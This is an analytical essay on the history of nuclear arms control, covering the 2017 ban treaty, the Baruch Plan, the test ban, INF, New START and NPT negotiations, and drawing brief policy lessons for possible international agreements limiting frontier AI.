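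The most practical decision was to create a UN-managed programme that matches communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and organisations offering help. The parties put off setting up a trust fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land. Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕* reports that a special committee will work on the fund and the parties will next meet in November 2028, with Indonesia as chair.

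The nuclear-armed states were not there, so the parties could only urge them to keep humans in control as they build AI into their command and early-warning systems. According to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026), the parties also pledged to challenge the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and to stigmatise any state's possession of nuclear weapons.

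### How the ban is supposed to work

Supporters of the treaty expected it to work indirectly and did not expect the nuclear-armed states to sign it soon. They thought a ban would stigmatize nuclear weapons, as the landmine ban had stigmatized mines. Banks would stop financing the companies that make them, and voters in allied countries would press their governments to leave the American nuclear umbrella. If a nuclear-armed state later decided to disarm, perhaps after a change of government, the treaty would already provide a legal framework.

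The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said that the treaty's norms already affect the states outside it. Melissa Parke of ICAN gave two examples from around the time of the conference: Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France expanded its compensation for test victims. Neither step affects any warheads, and veterans and victims have campaigned in both countries for decades, so it is hard to know how much the treaty contributed. A better example is the G20's declaration in November 2022 that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible". Six nuclear-armed states belong to the G20, and the treaty's parties had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier. But Russia had been making such threats over Ukraine, which gave the other members reason to object even without the treaty.

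Some investors have evidently pulled out of nuclear weapons producers, but the producers have not run short of money. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a project that ICAN runs with the Dutch peace group PAX, counted 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in these companies in 2021 and 260 in its report of early 2025, a drop of nearly a quarter. Over the last year of that period, however, the value of the shares and bonds the institutions held rose from about $477 billion to $514 billion.

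Allied governments have moved away from the treaty. Four NATO members observed the parties' first meeting in 2022, and three observed the second in 2023. None attended the March 2025 meeting, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Four years later, member countries are still divided* (2025) notes, and none attended the review conference. The Bulletin adds that public opinion in countries protected by US nuclear weapons had shifted in favour of nuclear weapons since 2022.

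### What the public thinks

The campaign's most encouraging numbers come from polls. YouGov surveys from late 2020, published by ICAN, showed very high support for joining the treaty in Belgium, Denmark, Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, even if the country had to be the first in NATO to do so. But the surveys asked a yes-or-no question. When researchers offered Dutch respondents more choices, a majority wanted to join only if the nuclear-armed states or other NATO allies did too.

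Experiments are more useful than polls here because they show how firm the support is. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans. Respondents read either no message, one of three arguments that the US government makes against the treaty, or a message about the views of a social group, and then said whether the United States should join. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reanalyzed the same data, confirmed the main results and added a comparison of men and women. The table gives the change in support, in percentage points, compared with people who read no message.

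| Message | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country needs nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| The ban undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| The ban has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| Views of a social group | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |

Without any message, 72 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men favoured joining, or roughly 65 per cent overall. The protection and enforcement arguments were therefore each enough to bring support below half. The margins of error are wide. Support among men who read about the Non-Proliferation Treaty rose by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 4.6, so the rise could easily be due to chance, though Daarstad and colleagues treat it as a real effect.

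The messages barely changed how respondents felt about nuclear arms in general. Americans can evidently dislike the weapons and still turn against the treaty when told that it is hard to enforce. The experiment favoured the government, though, because respondents never heard the campaign's answer. In a real ratification debate they would hear both sides, but they would hear the government's side many times.

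Japanese support looks much firmer. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people and found that about 75 per cent supported signing and ratifying. The government's arguments did not turn the majority against the treaty. Yet public opinion has not decided the policy. Japan has not joined, and it did not even send an observer to the March 2025 meeting, despite what the Arms Control Association describes as strong pressure at home to attend after an organisation of atomic bomb survivors won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. Japan also stayed away from the review conference.

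### The arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes the standard estimates, counted 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total has fallen since 2017, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI counted about 9,600 warheads available for military use in both January 2021 and January 2025. Over the same period, its estimate for China rose from 350 warheads to at least 600. The president of the General Assembly told the ban treaty's first review conference that the world's arsenal is likely to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

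The treaty has not visibly slowed any nuclear programme, though the evidence does not show that it made matters worse. Its supporters can reasonably say that stigma takes decades to work, but that claim is hard to refute if it has no time limit.

### The objection and the reply

The United States, Britain and France said on the day the treaty was adopted that they would never join it. They mainly argue that deterrence has kept the peace between major powers, and that a ban does nothing about the threats that make deterrence necessary. They add that the treaty lacks serious verification and distracts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the recognised nuclear powers have already promised to pursue disarmament. A related worry is that a successful campaign to stigmatise nuclear weapons might disarm only one side, because activists can put pressure on a government in Brussels or Washington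 but can do very little in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang.

The campaign has a good answer to the criticism that the ban harmed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty's review conferences failed in 2015, 2022 and May 2026, and the first failure came before the ban existed. Seth Shelden of ICAN blames the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies, who he says are expanding arsenals while most countries work for disarmament in good faith.

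The campaign also argues that American allies can join the ban and keep their security ties with Washington. *At cross purposes*, an analysis from the Dutch think tank HCSS, cites New Zealand and the Philippines, which have done both. These examples are somewhat reassuring for a country that wants to leave the nuclear umbrella, but less persuasive for Poland or Estonia, which border Russia and want more American protection.

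The reply on deterrence is weaker. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) reports that South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argued at the review conference that growing tension makes disarmament more urgent. He may be right about the danger to the world, but each nuclear-armed government is asking whether it would be safer if it disarmed while its rivals did not. South Africa's own example doesn't settle this, because it gave up its bombs around the end of the Cold War, when the threats it had built them against were receding.

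### When the owners refuse

A majority of states can now quickly write a ban on almost anything. The nuclear ban took less than seven months from mandate to adopted text, partly because none of the states negotiating it had to give up a weapon. Like A and B in the three-state example, the parties gained a legal text that the nuclear-armed states could join later, but no control over those states.

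When a few unwilling states hold a technology, the countries they depend on are more promising targets for a treaty campaign. Nuclear powers make their own warheads and need few foreign suppliers, so the 2017 treaty's clause against assisting them has little practical force. But American AI developers depend on foreign chips and equipment. If the supplier countries joined a treaty that barred them from assisting a forbidden kind of AI development, the treaty would restrict the United States without its consent.

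But most of these suppliers depend on American protection, and in 2017 such countries stayed away from the treaty negotiations when Washington asked them to. The Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, was the only NATO member to take part, and it voted against the treaty.

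## Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow

For half a century the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons with each other. This is the longest-running example of the great-power route. Their treaties led them to scrap thousands of missiles, which the 2017 nuclear ban has not done. But since February 2026, no treaty has capped either country's arsenal.

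### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In early 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of the report. The plan was mainly meant to make cheating easy to recognise. If no country could lawfully run such a plant, an inspector who found a country running one would not have to work out what it was for. Some recent proposals on superintelligence revive this plan.

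Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, the committee had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest that it mistrusted Moscow. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. He presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. It would have required states to destroy any existing bombs, which only the United States had, within three months.

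Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but each refused the order of steps the other proposed. Under the American plan, an international authority would first have surveyed uranium deposits and taken over nuclear plants everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs as the system proved itself. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and end its secret bomb project while the Americans kept their monopoly, in return for a promise that a later president or Congress might break. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

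The veto caused a similar quarrel. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide penalties. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most of these votes, since American allies and clients filled much of the early UN. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the majority useless. The talks dragged on until the first Soviet bomb test ended the American monopoly in August 1949.

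*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI. In Hatz's summary of the argument, this was a rare period when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly, but support faded because of secrecy, domestic politics and the growing Cold War. Better diplomacy might have kept the talks friendlier, but it is unlikely to have saved the plan, because within weeks of Hiroshima Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The later treaties that worked had both sides limit or destroy similar weapons on the same schedule, so neither had to go first. That was impossible when only one side had nuclear weapons.

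### Fallout and the call for a test ban

Pressure for the next agreement came largely from outside the two governments. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the force its designers expected. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The following month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and found that they contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women marched against testing under the name Women Strike for Peace.

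Scientists also worked on how to detect a violation. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* recounts how American aircraft with radiological sensors detected the first Soviet test in 1949. In 1958 American and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva agreed that a network of seismic sensors would be the most effective way to detect explosions, and thought 160 to 170 land stations would be enough. Within months, data from American underground tests showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed. Other American scientists calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. Opponents of a test ban in Washington used both findings to argue that only a visit to the site could settle a doubtful case.

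Negotiations had already been going on for years. A UN disarmament subcommittee discussed nuclear testing in the mid-1950s without result. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began their own talks in Geneva in October 1958 and soon paused their tests, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In March 1962 the talks moved to a committee of eighteen nations. Its eight non-aligned members proposed a compromise in which a commission of scientists would investigate suspicious tremors and the suspected country could invite inspectors. Each superpower read the vague wording as supporting its own position.

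The main dispute was over how many inspections a year each side would have to allow on its territory. The United States at first asked for 20 and eventually came down to seven. The Soviet Union never offered more than three and sometimes offered none, because it regarded inspectors as spies. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy accepting two or three. He believed that American officials had hinted this would be enough, and he had already persuaded his colleagues to agree. When the Americans asked for eight to ten, he felt tricked.

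### Eleven days in Moscow

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a leader of the American campaign against testing, helped to repair the damage. He visited Khrushchev in April 1963 and told Kennedy how aggrieved Khrushchev was. On 10 June Kennedy announced that the three governments would hold talks in Moscow, and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. He had turned down a similar ban that the United States and Britain offered the previous August.

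American, British and Soviet negotiators met on 15 July 1963 and initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It has no inspectors, because each side could detect the forbidden tests from outside the other's territory. The three governments signed it on 5 August and opened it to all states three days later. Over 100 had signed when it entered into force on 10 October. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after Norman Cousins and others, with Kennedy's encouragement, ran a public campaign for it.

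The protests shaped the treaty, but they don't explain why it came in 1963. Campaigners had been demanding a ban for nine years, and governments had been talking for most of that time. By 1963, the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, and both had given up trying to settle the inspection dispute. The treaty dealt with the fallout that the public could measure in its milk, and the movement against testing shrank once fallout declined. Both superpowers went on to carry out more tests underground than their total before the treaty.

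The treaty was open to every country, but the United States, Britain and Russia can each veto amendments, which need a majority that includes all three. In 1991 a group of non-aligned countries forced a conference on turning the partial ban into a complete one, and the United States and Britain made clear that they would block the change. France and China never joined. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

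### Why governments fear inspectors

The difference between three inspections and seven mattered to both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation. An arms race is expensive and often leaves the balance between two rivals roughly where it was, so both should prefer an agreed limit. Their failure to agree is usually explained by fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can remove this fear by allowing inspections, but its rival may then also learn other things, such as where the air defences are weak or how few missiles really work.

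In their model, state A monitors state B, which has promised not to arm. A deal has to meet two conditions. Under the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B does better by complying. Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack B, or to build weapons designed to exploit what it has learned.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. Suppose B gains 6 by cheating if A misses it and loses 4 if A catches it. If A detects cheating with probability *p*, B can expect 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 6 − 10*p*, from cheating, so B will comply if *p* is above 0.6. Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 to A, so A will break it if breaking it becomes worth more.

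| Monitoring | Chance of detection | B's expected gain from cheating | Value to A of breaking the deal, if the sites hold few other secrets | Value to A of breaking the deal, if they hold many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inspectors at agreed sites | 0.70 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| Inspectors anywhere | 0.95 | −3.5 | 7 | 9 |

State B cheats if the deal relies on satellites alone, and state A breaks the deal if inspectors can go anywhere. Inspections at agreed sites satisfy both states if those sites hold few other secrets. If the sites hold many, none of these levels of monitoring works, even though both states would gain from a limit. Better satellites could still make the deal work, because B would comply without inspections if the chance of detection rose to 0.65.

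Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. In the 1920s the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them, but failed to limit aircraft and armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1960s Washington and Moscow failed to agree to freeze their long-range missiles, but they agreed to limits in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces, although it had no banned weapons left by 1996. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and inspectors could have revealed how his guards protected him.

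In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed only cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a strong claim, since it hardly allows for governments that want superiority for its own sake. Coe and Vaynman reply that even those governments should prefer to get it cheaply. The Cold War evidence fits their theory well where negotiators argued about inspections, but less well where one side simply believed it could win the arms race.

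### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators avoided the trade-off. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any Western European capital. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering talks to limit both sides' weapons. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. Moscow refused. The American missiles began to arrive in 1983, after some of the largest demonstrations in Western European history, and Moscow walked out of the talks.

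Mobile missiles can move at night and hide from satellites, so a ban on them required inspectors. The United States first demanded access to any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union objected that inspectors would learn the characteristics of weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. The officials concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, as Coe and Vaynman describe.

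From 1986 the United States proposed a narrower plan to continuously monitor one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors at the gate used a scanner that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the rest of its design. The Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev had meanwhile decided that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

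Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. The checks worked in stages:

1. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases.
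2. Inspectors visited the listed sites to confirm the numbers.
3. Inspectors watched as each side burned, exploded or crushed its missiles.
4. For thirteen years each side could make a limited number of short-notice visits to declared sites, starting at 20 a year, and keep inspectors at the gate of one factory.
5. Both sides promised not to hide their missiles from each other's satellites.

By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Moscow accepted a treaty that made it give up more than twice as many missiles as Washington because both leaders cared about ending with none of the missiles it covered. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the nuclear warheads, which they could remove and reuse.

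### The treaties end

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty began after its inspections stopped in 2001. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said its range was only 480 kilometres. It in turn accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors. Years of meetings failed to resolve the dispute. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August, with NATO's support. Sixteen days later it tested its own ground-launched cruise missile.

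The Trump administration's second reason for leaving the INF Treaty was that China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the range that Washington and Moscow had given up. Washington had come to see a treaty between the two strongest powers of 1987 as a restriction that helped only China.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the verification systems of the INF Treaty, its long-range counterpart START and New START had no known major failures. This is consistent with what happened in 2014, since American intelligence detected Russia's missile. But detection only gives the other side a chance to respond. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that catches its rival cheating stops cooperating. Washington eventually did so, but Russia kept its missile.

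The United States had already withdrawn from another treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, without accusing Moscow of violating it. The treaty tightly limited each side's missile defences so that neither would need to build more missiles to overcome them. It allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Many arms treaties have a similar clause, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that states may disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missiles from smaller hostile states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia abandoned a pending agreement on long-range missiles the next day, and President Vladimir Putin later presented new Russian weapons as a response to American missile defences.

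New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last remaining nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026). Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits.

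New START allowed only one extension, as DW notes, and the two governments had used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had still given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump then called for a better treaty. His officials wanted it to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which New START had left out. China said it would not take part in disarmament talks at this stage.

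Coe and Vaynman's trade-off explains little of this. The United States and Russia had accepted each other's inspectors under New START for nine years and had found ways to protect their secrets. The treaty ended because of the war in Ukraine, American dissatisfaction with its scope and the rise of a third nuclear power. The theory is better at explaining why rivals fail to agree than why they let working agreements end.

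Russia said in February that it would continue to respect the limits as long as the United States did. Neither side can now inspect the other to check compliance, and either can stop complying without notice.

### Three presidents in Shenzhen

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in this format. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration is a political commitment and sets no limits on any arsenal. According to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, it gives no deadline or format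 for talks and no promise of a treaty.

Trump had wanted more. After the meeting, he told Reuters that Xi agreed with the idea of limits but that it was hard for a country to give up half its weapons (The Straits Times, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, 2026). Putin said the three had set no ambitious goal and that nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions (Hindustan Times, *Trump says deal on denuclearisation ‘hard to do psychologically’*).

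Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, called the result useful but far too little. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in January 2022, and that the five have held a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Before the meeting, Xi repeated China's call for a complete ban on nuclear weapons but left out its usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins any talks. This omission is the one hint of movement, and it may mean nothing.

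China's reluctance fits Coe and Vaynman's theory better than the end of New START does. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, against 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in Russia's. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces must survive an attack to deter one. A small force survives partly because its enemies do not know where all of it is. If China shared the data that Washington and Moscow once exchanged, it would help an attacker choose targets.

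ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) therefore suggests starting with steps that reveal little. The three countries could warn each other before test launches, as Russia already does with both the United States and China. More ambitiously, all three could observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it fills every launcher it has, so the limit would barely constrain it. But without inspections, the United States and Russia could not be sure that China was complying.

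### What depends on the two governments

Great powers are often slow to reach an agreement, but most of the delay comes before their governments want the same thing. Once they do, they can conclude one faster than any campaign coalition has.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Main verification | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | Each side's own sensors | Still in force |
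| ABM | 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | Satellites | US left in June 2002 |
| INF | 1980 | December 1987 | June 1988 | Inspectors and satellites | US left in August 2019 |
| New START | 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Inspectors, data exchange and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

This route's great advantage is that it binds the states that own the weapons and lets them check on each other. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, and the United States and Russia made nearly all of the cuts. Treaties account for only part of the reduction. The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for such large arsenals, and in autumn 1991 the first President Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching public promises, without a treaty. Nobody verified those promises, and Russia's remaining short-range weapons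 were among the American complaints about New START.

These treaties could last for decades. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, longer than the landmine ban has been so far. But a treaty between two states ends when either one leaves, while the landmine ban survived five withdrawals. Apart from the test ban and the non-proliferation treaty, which the superpowers drafted together for everyone, the agreements also did not restrain other countries.

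Rivals can make arms control agreements while they remain hostile, provided both leaders want a limit at the same time. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. A group of analysts in War on the Rocks, an American security journal, lists several mistakes in the current debate, including the belief that arms control is possible only when relations are good.

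Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the superpowers' later restraint to mutual vulnerability, which may have no counterpart in AI. Another article in War on the Rocks warns that an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly. If American officials expect a seven-month lead to become permanent, they have little reason to accept limits. Chinese officials who expect the same would have good reason to suspect that any American proposal is another Baruch Plan.

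## The non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of three of the most widely accepted arms treaties, and a larger group of states completed each text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapons. All three have around 190 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

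### Ireland raises the subject

India mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1956, but Ireland campaigned to stop it. In September 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, told the General Assembly that disarmament had stalled and that governments should meanwhile prevent more countries from getting nuclear weapons. As the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* explains, he proposed a bargain in which nuclear states would not supply the weapons and other states would not make them.

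The State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous", according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The United States wanted to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, to reassure them after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. Aiken withdrew his first draft and asked for a vote on a single paragraph, which said that more nuclear states would make peace harder to keep. The paragraph passed by 37 votes to 0, but 44 states abstained, most of them friends of the United States. Aiken raised the issue again every year until 1961. By then John F. Kennedy was president and more willing to help.

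*Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), an Irish diplomat's report to Dublin, shows how carefully Ireland prepared the final resolution. Ireland gave drafts to both superpowers beforehand and moved a mention of inspections into the preamble to please Moscow. It declined to co-sponsor a Swedish resolution that also asked whether states would refuse to host an ally's nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the Swedish text by 58 votes to 10, after the United States, Britain and several other NATO members had voted against it in committee. Ireland's resolution left out the question of hosting and passed without a vote, which suited France because it would have had to abstain in a roll call.

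Aiken suggested that experts from the nuclear powers draft the treaty, and that other countries join after those powers had signed. Ireland then kept out of the details. Only a country with no nuclear weapons and no alliance could easily have promoted the idea to both blocs, though opposition politicians in Dublin had complained that "a tiny country" had no business in such matters. The superpowers still took almost five more years to start negotiating seriously.

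### Talks in a hotel room

The main obstacle to the non-proliferation treaty was an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed the fleet, because it might give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. By summer 1966, Washington had all but abandoned the plan.

That July Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), showed the Soviet delegate Alexei Roshchin a short draft and presented it as a private idea that committed nobody. In September the two foreign ministers met twice in New York and set up a working group. Timerbaev (1999), one of its Soviet members, recalls in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the group usually met in the American chief delegate's room at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel and worked almost entirely in English to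 save time.

Both sides now wanted much the same thing, but an early draft banned transfers of nuclear weapons to members of "a military alliance". That would have publicly ruled out the fleet plan and humiliated the West German government, which had supported it. In December the negotiators settled on a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers an alliance without naming one. The wording also did not affect American bombs in Europe that stayed under American control, and Washington gave Moscow its written interpretation of this point the following April. According to the once-secret official history by ACDA, the Soviet Union neither accepted nor rejected the interpretation, and a rejection would have wrecked the treaty.

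The United States had not consulted its allies on the wording, and the West German chancellor publicly attacked the American negotiator. Settling the core terms in private was quicker, but the United States then spent months explaining the result to its allies.

### The blank article

On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented separate but identical drafts to the eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that had earlier discussed the test ban. Moscow had declined to submit a joint draft. President Johnson said that day that the treaty was within reach for the first time (*Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, 1967). Time magazine noted that one vital article in the drafts was blank.

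Article III was to cover safeguards, the inspections and records that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material from power stations to bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to carry them out everywhere. Five of the six members of Euratom, the Western European nuclear community, would have to accept safeguards because they had no nuclear weapons, and they wanted to keep Euratom's own inspectors. The Soviet Union objected that this meant allies would inspect each other. West Germany and Italy feared that East European inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and that France, the sixth member and a nuclear power, would not have to accept the same inspections.

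Filling the gap took almost five months. In the final version, each party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, which it may negotiate alone or together with others. Euratom's members could therefore negotiate as a group, and the IAEA could use Euratom's records as long as it confirmed for itself that nothing was missing. To answer the charge of discrimination, the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection, but the Soviet Union refused to do the same.

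Leaving the inspections article blank was risky, because the rest of the treaty meant little without it. But the published draft gave both superpowers more to lose by walking away. Fisher warned in November that the treaty might collapse if the talks lost momentum.

### What the other states won

The committee worked by consensus. Its permanent co-chairs, the United States and the Soviet Union, decided together which changes to recommend. Their allies and the eight non-aligned members demanded substantial concessions in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, and won some of them.

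| Subject | What the co-chairs accepted | What they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear power | An "inalienable right" to peaceful use, with exchange of technology | Cheap nuclear fuel for countries without weapons |
| Disarmament | A duty to negotiate in good faith | A duty to take any named step, such as ending all nuclear tests |
| Review | A conference after five years, then every five years if a majority asks | Automatic conferences |
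| Duration | A conference after 25 years to decide on extension | A right to leave if disarmament made no progress |
| Security | A Security Council resolution that restated existing duties | A promise in the treaty not to use nuclear weapons against members without them |
| Peaceful explosions, for digging canals and the like | Help from the nuclear powers | A right to build the devices |

Mexico and Sweden won the most changes, largely by proposing ones the superpowers could accept. The Soviet Union itself supplied the phrase "inalienable right", according to the NonPro Archive (2023). Brazil and India asked for the right to make peaceful nuclear explosive devices, which would have been indistinguishable from bombs, and did not get it.

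The General Assembly took up the text in spring 1968. On 13 May, American and Soviet diplomats counted only 60 to 80 delegations ready to support it. They agreed in private on what ACDA calls "cosmetic changes" and made small revisions to the articles on peaceful use and peaceful explosions. Twenty more states then co-sponsored the resolution. When Fisher resisted further Latin American amendments, a Chilean delegate accused him of making "arguments of authority". On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Sixty-two countries signed on the first day, and it entered into force in March 1970.

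### Who stayed out

The NPT has 191 parties by the UN's count, which includes North Korea. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. An Indian cabinet committee decided against signing in April 1968, apparently for domestic reasons, and Pakistan would not sign without India. Israel's foreign minister told Washington that his country could not commit itself for 25 years while surrounded by hostile neighbours. France and China joined only in 1992. North Korea, a party since 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

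Five countries had nuclear weapons when the superpowers presented their draft, and nine have them today. In 1966 the Soviet foreign ministry listed ten countries that might soon start making them: Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Only India and Israel did, and neither signed the treaty. The NPT was not the only reason the other eight abstained, since most of them had a superpower's protection. But it gave each of them some assurance that its neighbours were also abstaining, and it provided for inspectors to check.

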